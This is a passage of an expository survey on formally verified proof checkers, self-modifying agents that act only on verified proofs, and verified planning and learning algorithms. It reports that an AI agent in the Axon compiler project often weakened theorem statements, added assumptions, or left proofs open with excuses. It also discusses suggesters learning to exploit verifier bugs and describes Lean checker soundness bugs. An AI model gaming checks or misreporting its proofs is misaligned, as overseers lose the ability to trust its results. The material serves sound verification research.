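HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL are based on higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about all functions or all properties as well as about all numbers. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues used HOL4 to verify a proof checker modelled on HOL Light's. They specified that the checker accepts only true statements, so they first had to define truth, which they did using set theory. Each type stands for a set, and each term for a member of one. A model is a choice of sets and members that fits the axioms and definitions so far, and a statement is valid if it is true in every model.

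They then proved the logic sound, which means that its rules lead from valid statements only to valid statements. One of HOL Light's rules is

```
from  s = t  and  t = u,  conclude  s = u
```

If both premises are valid, s and t stand for the same thing in every model, and so do t and u. Therefore s and u do too, and the conclusion is valid.

John Harrison had already verified the rules of HOL Light, leaving out definitions. Definitions need more care because a bad one can make the logic inconsistent. If a user could introduce a number c with the property c = c + 1, the checker would accept a proof of 0 = 1. HOL therefore requires a proof that something with the property exists before the user can name it. Kumar and his co-authors proved that if the axioms and definitions have a model, they still have one after the user adds a definition in this way.

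The rest of the work resembles the work on the word counter. The team wrote the checker as functions in logic, closely following HOL Light's OCaml code, and proved that these functions accept only what the rules allow. The CakeML translator then turned the functions into CakeML code with certificates.

### Why the proof needs an extra assumption

Soundness alone does not rule out a contradiction. If HOL's axioms contradicted each other, they would have no model, so every statement would count as valid. (The CakeML compiler's theorem had a similar fault when its assumption about pointers could never hold.) Showing that HOL is consistent, meaning that it can't prove a contradiction, requires finding a model of its axioms.

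For most of HOL this is possible. Without the axiom that an infinite type exists, a model can consist entirely of finite sets whose members are finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. Kumar and colleagues constructed these sets in HOL4 and so proved HOL without infinity consistent. The complete logic needs a much larger universe of sets, and here the theorem has a condition:

```
if    some universe of sets satisfies Zermelo's axioms,
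      including the axiom that an infinite set exists
then  HOL with all its axioms is consistent
```

Zermelo's axioms are part of ZFC, the standard set theory, so a mathematician who accepts ZFC will accept the condition. But no proof in HOL4 can remove it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. HOL4 uses the same logic as the checker being verified, so a HOL4 proof that the universe exists would also prove HOL consistent, which is possible only if HOL is inconsistent. Any such proof about a complete checker has to assume something stronger than the checker's own logic.

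### Candle

The verified checker became the core of Candle, an interactive theorem prover that copies HOL Light. In *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, Abrahamsson (2022) describes how he and his colleagues extended the proof from the checker to the whole prover.

In HOL Light, a theorem is a value of a special data type, and only the checker's functions can create such values. Users can therefore search for proofs with any code. This design goes back to Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s and usually relies on the programming language's type system to prevent forged theorems. Candle instead has a direct proof that only the checker's functions can create theorem values, whatever code a user enters. The CakeML compiler's theorem extends this result to machine code, so anything the running program presents as a theorem is valid in the set-theoretic sense. Abrahamsson knew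 of no other interactive prover for HOL with a proof this complete.

Candle also has a verified rule for fast calculation inside proofs. Other provers tend to calculate slowly, or gain speed by running code that their checkers don't control.

HOL4, whose own checker is unverified, checked the proof of Candle. Kumar accepts that "a line must be drawn somewhere", but proposes that a theorem prover should be able to verify its own implementation, much as a compiler should be able to compile itself. Passing this test would be limited evidence, because a prover that accepts false proofs might also accept a false proof of its own correctness. Rechecking proofs with a different program partly addresses this problem. Abrahamsson built and verified a separate checker for OpenTheory, a format in which several HOL provers can record their proofs. The checker's soundness theorem also extends to machine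 code.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released Botworld, a simulated world for studying agents that are part of their environment. Botworld is a grid of squares containing robots, each of which runs a program on a small simulated computer. Robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. In one possible game, a second robot holds a valuable item and will bring it to the player's home square only if it inspects the player's robot and finds a program that does nothing. To win, the player's robot must go to the other robot and replace its own program with an idle one.

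The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* records a $36,750 grant to Kumar to build a toy model of agents that reason about changing themselves. In a talk of the same title, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) explain that the goal was a Botworld robot that could replace its program with a provably safe one of the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for instance, that a certain other robot is never destroyed.

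Their design has two parts. The suggester is a sophisticated, untrusted program that proposes a command, together with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. The verifier is a simple program that checks the proof:

```
(command, proof) = suggester(observation, default)
if verify(observation, default, command, proof)
then do command
else do default
```

Only the verifier has to be correct, just as CompCert relies on the correctness of its checker rather than of its register allocator. On the factory cart, the default action might be to brake.

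Some commands replace the robot's program. To justify such a command, the suggester has to prove that every action the successor will ever take is safe. The successor has the same design, so it will depart from its default only when its own verifier has accepted a proof that the action is safe. But the current robot still has to prove that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

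Let T be the logic that both robots use. Write □X for "T proves X", and let S be the statement that some action is safe. The current robot needs T to prove

```
□S → S
```

Löb's theorem is that T can prove this only if it also proves S. The derivation uses three facts about T:

- If T proves X, it also proves □X.
- T proves that □X and □(X → Y) together imply □Y.
- T proves □X → □□X.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. T proves that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S", or □L → S. Gödel's methods show how to construct such a sentence. T can then reason as follows:

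```
1.  L → (□L → S)        by the choice of L
2.  □L → □(□L → S)      from 1
3.  □L → (□□L → □S)     from 2
4.  □L → □S             from 3, since □L → □□L
5.  □L → S              from 4 and the assumption □S → S
6.  L                   from 5, by the choice of L
7.  □L                  from 6, since T has now proved L
8.  S                   from 5 and 7
```

The derivation uses no information about the action. If the robot could justify this trust for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the most destructive one. Replacing S with 0 = 1 gives Gödel's theorem. The statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

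The difficulty is with proofs the robot hasn't seen. If the robot has a proof that braking is safe, it can check each step and draw the conclusion itself. But a successor is worth building because it will find plans and proofs that the current robot can't, so the current robot has to rely on a general principle about all of them.

Kumar and Fallenstein discuss two partial solutions. The first uses a series of logics in which T₁₀₀ can prove that whatever T₉₉ proves is true, T₉₉ can do the same for T₉₈, and so on. A robot using T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But each successor has a weaker logic than the robot that built it, and the series eventually runs out. The second solution, model polymorphism, replaces the fixed numbers with a variable κ. The logic at level κ + 1 accepts proofs at level κ, and leaving κ unspecified in the proofs is meant to avoid the need for a weaker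 logic in each successor.

Candle's soundness theorem amounts to one step down such a series, since HOL with an extra assumption about sets proves that ordinary HOL is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar had used this idea in the HOL4 reflection library they presented in 2015. With a strong enough assumption about sets, the library lets a user conclude φ from "HOL proves φ".

An agent's designers can also avoid the obstacle by never letting the agent replace its verifier. Löb's theorem limits what the agent can prove about its own logic, but the designers can assume that the logic is sound, as Candle's developers do, and prove from outside that the verifier blocks every unsafe command. Their proof would hold for any suggester, including one that keeps learning. An agent that is also allowed to redesign its verifier would still face the obstacle.

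### What was built, and what was missing

By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld in HOL4, designed the two-part agent and proved part of its correctness. The library for model polymorphism was unfinished, and so was Candle, which was going to check the agent's proofs.

Running the suggester was difficult because the agent receives it as data but has to execute it as a program. Kumar and Fallenstein pasted the suggester's code into the agent's because CakeML had no verified way to run new code while a program was already running. CakeML's developers later added one, and Candle uses it to run what its users type, so this part of the design would be easier to build now.

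The size of the proofs was a harder problem. A suggester's proof has to refer to Botworld's rules, a measure of how well a game went, and the definitions behind model polymorphism, so the logic that the verifier checks must contain copies of all of these. The reflection library's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun a second version that assumed as many definitions as possible as axioms instead of constructing them.

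They thought a complete self-improving agent was possible but would take about four more person-years, on top of more than 25 for the tools it builds on, which include CakeML, its translator and Candle. They don't break down the total for the tools, but it suggests that CakeML took much more work than its line count implies. Nobody seems to have finished the agent.

Kumar and Fallenstein did not present the project as a step towards verifying AI systems in general, since their slides call such proofs "premature" because "specifications for AI [are] still unclear". They chose self-modification because they thought formal methods could already teach people something about it. Botworld partly avoids the specification problem, since its rules are a program and "this robot survives" has an exact meaning there. They suggested reducing other safety problems to functional correctness, as the seL4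 team had done when it used the kernel's proofs to argue that a larger system was secure. They also wanted designs for agents that reason without proofs, since requiring them to prove everything would rule out most of what a learning agent does.

### Bugs in Lean's proof checker

For many years proof checkers had few known soundness bugs, but people rarely tried to break them. In 2026 AI agents began to write proofs too long for anyone to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) mentions Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to 13 million lines of Lean after 11 days. People have to rely on the checker for a proof that long. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) recommends further tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code, including its statements. "What the top-level specification of a learning agent would have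 to say" discusses what such statements mean.

AI models had also become good at finding bugs. On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program make Lean accept any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. These risks are a reason to isolate an agent's verifier from its suggester, for example by running them as separate programs on seL4.

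The next bug was more serious because isolation did not help. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, presumably the CakeML developer, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean users can define data types that refer to themselves, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. For such a type, the checker generates a helper type. If the definition had a parameter that none of the data used, the parameter was missing from the helper type and the checker never examined it. A meaningless expression in that position could then lead to a contradiction. Lean's front end would have rejected the expression, but a program can send a definition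 straight to the checker.

Many users recheck important proofs with nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did examine the parameter that Lean's checker had skipped, but the version people first used had an unrelated bug, which had been fixed a week earlier. The disproof contained an expression in that parameter that the buggy version accepted.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck, which systems in the LCF tradition don't need to do. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first one. The evidence changed within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes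 in Lean's checker, and nanoda caught all of those that de Moura reported on 1 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released on 21 August, lists more bugs with mixed results:

| Bug in Lean's checker | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unused parameters escaped examination (July) | An old version accepted the false proof because of a different bug |
| Mistakes found with OpenAI's model (reported 1 August) | Caught them all |
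| Remembered comparisons changed later answers (August) | Caught both false proofs |
| A test for whether an expression is a proposition gave the wrong answer (August) | Accepted the false proof |
| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory (August) | Not affected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The third bug shows how a reasonable optimisation can break a checker. Lean's checker often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones, so it may accept a = b and b = c but not a = c. To save time, the checker grouped expressions it had found equal. After accepting the first two equations, it would therefore accept the third, although it would have rejected the third if it had checked that one first. An attacker could use this inconsistency to derive a contradiction. The fix was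 to store each result separately.

Such bugs matter more for an agent with a verifier than for a mathematician, because a suggester that learns to get its commands accepted might learn to exploit a bug in the verifier. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says this is still theoretical for Lean, since he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit the checker without being asked to. However, agents have succeeded when people asked them to exploit it.

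### Verified checkers for Lean

In October 2026, Lean began to include con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof of consistency (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, Anthropic's model Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved that every collection of definitions and theorems the checker accepts has a model in set theory. This would rule out a mistake like the one with the unused parameters, because a collection that contains a contradiction has no model.

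As with HOL, the proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, but Lean needs a stronger assumption. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove they exist.

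Despite the extra assurance, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official checker on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and checks the library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. People used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

Candle's proof extends to machine code, while con-leche's stops at functions in Lean, whose compiler and runtime are unverified. A bug in either could make the running program accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, that the Rust version refines con-leche's algorithm. This version, con-ron, depends on Rust's compiler and runtime instead. These are very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so a false proof would have to exploit a different bug in each to pass both checkers.

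A second checker helps only if its mistakes differ from the first's, though they don't have to be completely independent. Two checkers written from the same design can share a logical error even if they use different programming languages. One of the August bugs led both Lean's checker and nanoda to accept an invalid proof, and a third checker, lean4lean, had the unused-parameter bug because its programmers had copied that part of the official design. A consistency proof removes this kind of error, and a second compiler and runtime guard against errors in compiling and running the checker. The official Lean checker checked con-leche's consistency proof, so rechecking that proof with other programs would also be useful.

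Lean users can now run the official checker and four others on a proof with one command. An agent could do the same and act only when all five accept, but it would then fall back on its default whenever any checker failed or ran out of time.

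## Planning and learning algorithms with proofs that reach running code

Kumar and Fallenstein's agent can propose actions by any method, since its verifier checks every proposal. For small planning problems, a more direct option is to prove the planner itself correct. Most such work concerns Markov decision processes, and several verified solvers for them can handle standard benchmark problems. Verified learning algorithms are rarer than verified planners.

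### A cart with two states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions whose results are partly random. It has a set of states and, for each state s, a set of available actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a state is the expected total of the discounted rewards from following it from that state.

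Suppose the factory cart is either running or stuck, and γ is 0.9:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Drive slowly | 1 | Running |
| Running | Drive fast | 2 | Running or stuck, with probability ½ each |
| Stuck | Reset | −2 | Running |

Always driving slowly is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the running state and −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 from the stuck state. Always driving fast is worth about 7.6 and 4.8, so driving slowly is optimal.

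Value iteration finds the optimal policy without comparing whole policies. It starts with any estimate v of the states' values and repeatedly replaces it with a new estimate Lv, which looks one step further ahead:

```
(Lv)(s) = the maximum over actions a of   r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)
```

Starting from zero, the cart's estimates are:

| Iteration | Running | Stuck | Better action when running |
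|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | Fast |
| 2 | 2.8 | −0.2 | Slow |
| 3 | 3.52 | 0.52 | Slow |
| 49 | 9.949 | 6.949 | Slow |
| 50 | 9.954 | 6.954 | Slow |

The first iteration prefers fast driving because it ignores everything after the next reward. The estimates approach 10 and 7 but never reach them, so the algorithm needs a rule for when to stop. If the user wants a policy within ε of the optimum, it stops once no state's estimate changes by as much as

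```
ε(1 − γ) / (2γ)
```

For ε = 0.1 this is 0.01/1.8, or about 0.0056. The estimates change by 0.0057 between iterations 48 and 49, and by 0.0051 between iterations 49 and 50, so the algorithm stops at iteration 50. It returns the policy that picks the best action according to its final estimates.

The rule works because L multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ. If the last change was at most δ, further changes would be at most γδ, γ²δ and so on, for a total of at most γδ/(1 − γ). When δ is below the threshold, this total is less than ε/2 = 0.05, so the estimates are within 0.05 of the optimal values. The same argument, with the returned policy's action in place of the best action, shows that the policy's true value is within 0.05 of the estimates. The policy is therefore within 0.1 of the optimum in every state. In this example, the policy is exactly optimal, and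 the estimates are about 0.046 too low.

The bound is about expected reward, so a single run of the cart can still go much worse.

### From the algorithm to Standard ML

In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) proved this bound in Isabelle/HOL and derived a program that satisfies it. They also verified an algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps, and three alternatives to value iteration. Policy iteration computes the exact value of a policy, improves the policy, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Modified policy iteration saves time by only approximating that value. Gauss-Seidel value iteration uses each new estimate immediately. In the cart's first iteration, it would compute the stuck state's value from the new estimate of 2 for the running state, and get −0.2 instead of −2.

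A reader of the theorem has to trust its definition of a policy's value. Earlier formalisations defined it as a sum of expected rewards, one for each step. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz instead constructed the probability space of all infinite sequences of states and actions and took the expected total reward over it, as textbooks do. They proved that the two definitions agree. Their optimum also covers policies that are randomised or depend on the whole history, so no such policy is better than the returned one by more than ε.

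Schäffeler and Abdulaziz mostly followed Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook, and found a gap in its proof for the Gauss-Seidel method. The proof assumes that one choice of actions is best in all states. This isn't obvious when estimates change during an iteration, because the action chosen in one state affects the numbers used for later states. They closed the gap by building the choice one state at a time, which works because each state depends on new estimates only for the states before it. The book also doesn't prove that the final policy is within ε of the optimum. To prove that, they had to change the algorithm's last step so that it picks the policy with a Gauss-Seidel update instead of an ordinary one.

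The program comes from the abstract algorithm in several steps:

1. The abstract algorithm works with real numbers and mathematical functions, and much of it can't run.
2. The next version uses finite sets and finite maps, without fixing how a computer stores them. A proof shows that it gives the same results.
3. The concrete version stores the MDP as an array with one entry per state. Each entry is a search tree that leads from actions to rewards and next states. Fractions replace the real numbers.
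4. Isabelle's code generator, which is unverified, translates this version into Standard ML. An unverified program reads the problem from a file.

The proofs and definitions come to about 13,000 lines.

Exact fractions make the program slow. In the cart example, the running state's estimate after 50 iterations has 49 digits after the decimal point, and larger problems have many such numbers. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore also tried floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but loses the guarantee because rounding errors can build up. They tested the programs on 47 problems from a 2018 planning competition, with a limit of four hours and 4 GB of memory for each. PRISM and Storm, which they used for comparison, are established tools for analysing probabilistic systems:

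| Solver | Arithmetic | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Verified value iteration | Exact | 24 |
| The same algorithm, without the guarantee | Floating point | 41 |
| PRISM's value iteration | Floating point | 35 |
| Storm | Exact | 29 |
| Unverified iterations, then the verified program | Floating point, then exact | 40 |

The comparison with PRISM is a little unfair, because PRISM is a general tool designed for more compact problem descriptions. Comparing the first two rows is more informative and suggests that exact arithmetic is the main source of overhead.

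### Iterating fast and checking once

The setup in the last row of the table recovers nearly all the lost speed and keeps the guarantee. An unverified Rust program runs the iterations in floating point and passes its final estimates to the verified program as a starting point. The verified program's theorem holds for any starting point, so nothing has to be proved about the Rust program.

Suppose the Rust program returns 9.99 and 6.99 for the cart. One exact iteration gives 9.991 and 6.991. The change of 0.001 is below the threshold of 0.0056, so the verified program stops and returns the slow policy. If a bug made the Rust program return nonsense, the verified program would keep iterating until the change fell below the threshold.

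CompCert's register allocator similarly splits proposing an allocation from checking it, but compilation fails if the checker rejects the allocation. Here the checker is itself a solver, so a bad suggestion slows planning instead of leaving the agent without a plan.

### Problems too large to list

A table of states quickly becomes too big as variables are added. A network of 19 computers, each either working or broken, has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 states. Factored MDPs describe each state with separate variables, such as one for each computer. In a ring-shaped network, for instance, whether a computer works in the next step depends only on its own condition and that of the computer before it, so a small table for each computer is enough to describe how the network changes.

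Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, verified an algorithm by Carlos Guestrin and colleagues for these problems. It approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of simple functions, such as one that is 1 if computer 3 works and 0 if it doesn't. In each round, the algorithm finds the weights that best fit the current policy, derives a better policy from them, and computes the largest difference between the approximate values and what looking one step ahead would give. Call this difference err. If the weights stop changing, the theorem is

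```
(1 − γ) · (largest error in the approximate values) ≤ 2γ · err
```

With γ = 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the approximate values are wrong by at most 18 times err. It doesn't guarantee a good result, because err may be large if the simple functions fit the problem badly. A user learns err only after running the program.

Finding the weights is a linear programming problem, which means minimising a linear function, the objective, subject to linear inequalities. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used an existing solver, SoPlex, and verified a checker for its answers rather than the solver itself. SoPlex returns a solution and a second set of numbers, the dual solution, which implies a lower limit on the objective for any solution. If the first solution meets all the inequalities and its objective value equals that limit, it must be optimal. The exported Scala program treats the solver as a mathematical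 function that always returns the same output for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé noted the same assumption for CompCert's OCaml procedures. The assumption is harmless here because the program never compares two answers from SoPlex.

The proof again exposed problems in the original description. One formula omitted some of the variables that a quantity depends on, and different parts of the linear program could use the same variable name for different things.

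On the ring of 19 computers, the program took 92 seconds, including 30 in SoPlex. For larger rings, SoPlex could not find an exact solution. Two-thirds of the development's about 20,000 lines concern the step from the algorithm to executable code.

### Floating point with a guarantee

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) uses floating-point arithmetic instead of exact fractions. It also addresses a different question, how likely an MDP is to reach certain states. For a cart, this could be the probability of ever entering an occupied zone under the best or worst policy.

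Such problems have no discount, so the stopping rule above doesn't apply. Suppose the cart has a 0.001 chance per step of entering the zone and otherwise stays where it is. The true probability of entering eventually is 1. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 and first updates it to 0.001. A program that stops when the change is below 0.01 would report a probability of 0.001. Interval iteration avoids this error by computing lower and upper bounds and stopping only when they are close. In this example the upper bound stays at 1, so the program continues.

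Kohlen and colleagues' program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so rounding can widen the interval but can't exclude the true probability. Their theorem connects the definition of an MDP to code in LLVM's intermediate language, which lies between source languages and machine code. If the program starts with a well-formed MDP, the true probability in every state lies between the two bounds it returns.

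A lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 would satisfy this theorem for any MDP. Kohlen and colleagues proved that the bounds converge in exact arithmetic, but the proof doesn't apply to floating-point arithmetic. In tests on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states, the bounds always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The verified program was about as fast as two unverified versions in mcsta, the analysis tool it plugs into.

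The guarantee depends on the rest of mcsta, which reads the model and merges certain groups of states beforehand. The theorem would not apply if a bug in that code produced an ill-formed MDP. The compiler from LLVM's language to machine code is also unverified. Still, this work is the best evidence so far that a verified planner doesn't have to be slow.

### Learning algorithms

The solvers above need the MDP's probabilities as input. Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, does without them. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action and adjusts it after each step, where α is the step size:

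```
Q(s, a)  ←  Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
```

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that these estimates converge with probability 1, even when the data come from one continuing run instead of independent samples. It proves the same for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy. These theorems are about update rules and would still need to be linked to running code. Convergence also doesn't limit how long learning takes, so an agent could behave badly for a billion steps and still converge.

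*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) presents a learner whose program and proof are the same artifact. Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm learns an unknown finite automaton, a machine that reads a word letter by letter and then accepts or rejects it. The learner can ask a teacher whether the automaton accepts a particular word, or whether the learner's current guess at the automaton is right. If the guess is wrong, the teacher can reply with a counterexample, a word that the guessed automaton classifies incorrectly.

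The learner keeps a table of the answers. Two words lead to the same state of the guess if they have had the same results with every ending tried so far. Each counterexample forces the learner to distinguish at least one more state. The guess can never have more states than the smallest correct automaton, so the process must end. The theorems need different assumptions about the teacher:

| Result | What the teacher must satisfy |
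|---|---|
| The learner stops | Some finite automaton matches all its answers about words, and every counterexample is genuine |
| The result is no larger than the smallest correct automaton | The same |
| The result is correct | Also, it approves a guess only if the guess is right |

The last condition is hard to meet outside mathematics. Mascherbauer and Aichernig's example teacher tests each guess on 500 random words of ten letters and approves it if it finds no mistake. Suppose the unknown automaton accepts only words that contain eleven *a*'s in a row. A guess that rejects everything would pass every test, so the learner would stop with a one-state automaton, although a correct one needs twelve states. The first two results would still hold. A cart that learned how a lift's controls work by pressing buttons would have the same problem, because a finite number of tests can't rule out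 a rare sequence of presses with a different effect.

In Lean, the theorems are about the same functions that run, so this learner doesn't need a separate code generator like Isabelle's, but it does rely on Lean's unverified compiler. The artifact has about 2,400 lines, roughly three-quarters of them proofs. The authors wrote the core, and Claude Opus 5.5 later added several of the final theorems and the proofs about the example teacher.

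### A complete chain for a small agent

Consider an agent that keeps its MDP in a table, like the two-state cart. It counts how often each action leads to each state, turns the counts into probabilities, solves the MDP by value iteration and acts on the result. These are the links it would need:

| Link | What exists |
|---|---|
| From the real surroundings to the table of probabilities | An assumption, or a statistical estimate |
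| From the definition of an optimal policy to value iteration | Proved in Isabelle |
| From value iteration to executable Isabelle functions | Proved in Isabelle and joined to the link above |
| From Isabelle functions to CakeML source code | A verified compiler exists, but nobody seems to have used it on an MDP solver |
| From CakeML source code to machine code | Proved in HOL4 |
| From machine code to a processor | Proved in HOL4 for Silver and joined to the link above; trusted for ordinary chips |

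The compiler in the fourth row is Hupel and Nipkow's front end. *Verified Code Generation from Isabelle/HOL* (Hupel, 2019) describes how it translates executable Isabelle functions, in several steps, into CakeML syntax trees, the form of a program after parsing. This compiler could replace Isabelle's unverified code generator in Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's solver.

Some work would remain at both of its ends. The 2018 version's theorem guaranteed that any result the compiled program returned was right, but a program that ran forever also satisfied it, so the proof that value iteration stops would have to be carried over to the compiled code. That version also didn't use CakeML's built-in integers, and a solver that computes with large fractions needs fast integers. At the lower end, the front end's theorem is in Isabelle and the compiler's is in HOL4. Combining them means either trusting that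 the two copies of CakeML's definition agree or moving one of the theorems into the other system. The logics are closely related, so this gap looks easier to close than the one between seL4's proofs and CompCert.

It might be shorter to move only the last iteration into HOL4. For a finite table, that iteration needs only sums, products and comparisons of fractions, which CakeML's own translator can handle. Someone would have to prove the stopping rule again in HOL4, but could leave the faster algorithms unverified.

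Neither route covers the code around the solver. Dividing counts to get probabilities gives 0/0 for an action that the cart has never tried, and the solver's theorem applies only if the probabilities for each action add up to 1. The agent also needs a loop that reads sensors, decides when to plan again and sends commands. All of this is ordinary code that people could verify with existing tools. An agent that uses a neural network instead of a table would need much more verification ("Neural-network inference code: arithmetic, GPU programs and compilers").

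### When the model is an estimate

The solver's theorem holds for every table, so it stays true however often the agent updates its counts, but it guarantees only that the policy is near-optimal for the current table. Suppose the cart has been lucky and estimates that driving fast gets it stuck with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.5. In the estimated MDP, driving fast is worth about 16.7 from the running state and driving slowly is worth 10, so the verified solver correctly returns the fast policy. On the real floor, that policy is worth about 7.6, which is 2.4 below the optimum, although the user asked for a policy within 0.1.

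To get a theorem about the real cart, someone has to add a bound on the error in the estimate. If p is the probability of getting stuck, the value of driving fast from the running state is

```
(2 − 1.8p) / (0.1 + 0.09p)
```

An error of Δ in p changes this by at most 36Δ and doesn't affect the value of driving slowly. The returned policy is therefore within 0.1 + 36Δ of the true optimum. To keep the loss below 1, the estimate of p has to be accurate to within 0.025. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, 3,000 independent attempts at driving fast give an estimate this accurate with a probability of at least 95%.

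The final theorem would then state that, with a probability of at least 95% over the data, the machine code returns a policy within 1 of the optimum. This is weaker than the solver's own theorem because the bound is ten times looser and can fail. It also does not cover the reward lost while collecting the data, which regret bounds measure ("What the top-level specification of a learning agent would have to say").

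The assumptions behind it are harder to check than those about compilers. The attempts must be independent, and p must stay the same. If the wheels wear down, old data become misleading. If the cart gets stuck mainly when it carries a heavy load, "running" is too coarse a description, and no single value of p is right, however much data the agent collects.

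## Whole systems proved at the binary level with AI agents

Writing the proofs has been the most laborious part of building most chains so far. In 2026 researchers began to hand this work to AI agents, which are language models that edit files and rerun a proof assistant until it accepts the result. Proofs became much longer but took much less effort to produce. Some projects could then prove theorems directly about a program's machine code, without a verified compiler.

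### Single lemmas and a compiler pass

A language-model system presented at the OSDI conference in 2026 proved 77.6% of the seL4 lemmas in its evaluation. This task is much easier than the original proof of the kernel, because people had already found the invariants, written the definitions and divided the argument into true statements of manageable size. seL4's proofs are also public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

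Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had an agent prove a whole pass of CertiCoq, the compiler from Rocq functions to C. The pass gives a name to every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes

```
let a = g(x) in
let b = f(a) in
b
```

The central theorem covers such a piece of code followed by any remaining program k. If the source expression has the value v, running the translated code and then k gives the same result as running k with v already stored under the right name. The theorem includes k because, in an expression like f(g(x)), the code for f always runs after the code for g(x). The toy compiler's proof needed an arbitrary starting stack for a similar reason.

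The agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, produced about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou explained some of the reasoning to it in English and reviewed the proofs, but wrote none of the Rocq code. She had once tried this proof by hand and set it aside as too complex. But the agent had a good template in the proof of a closely related pass, which had taken experts several months. The new theorem covers only programs that terminate. The agent found that the older proof's argument about programs that run forever fails for this pass, and proved a counterexample. The restriction to terminating programs matters less here than it would for a C compiler, because Rocq functions always terminate.

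### A compiler in 34 days

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a complete compiler that an agent wrote in Lean under Rinard's supervision, including the definition of its source language, Axon. The proofs run from the syntax tree to Arm assembly code, but don't cover the parser or the program that prints the assembly.

One theorem is the usual refinement result. Another is that the compiler always produces code for a well-formed program, which rules out Leroy's example of a useless compiler that reports an error on every input. Rinard could prove this because he treated optimisations separately. Each optimisation returns a new version of the program with a certificate, and a verified checker tests whether the certificate shows that the two versions agree. If it doesn't, the compiler discards the optimisation and continues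 with the slower code. CompCert, by contrast, stops compiling when its checker rejects a register allocation. Rinard's design also makes the compiler easy to change. The agent once added a new register-allocation heuristic within minutes, without changing any proofs.

Finding proofs took the overwhelming majority of the agent's time, and the code was so far ahead of the proofs that the project "spent most of its time unverified". When a proof was difficult, the agent often tried to weaken the theorem's conclusion, add assumptions, or leave part of the proof open and explain why this was acceptable. Lean can list the open parts automatically, but it can't detect that a theorem is weaker than intended, so someone has to read the final statement.

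Testing caught a bug that the proofs could have missed. The register allocator used register x18, which macOS reserves. Axon's machine model describes what the processor does with x18 but doesn't include Apple's conventions. The agent then added an explicit check on which registers the compiler may use.

### A theorem about what appears on a screen

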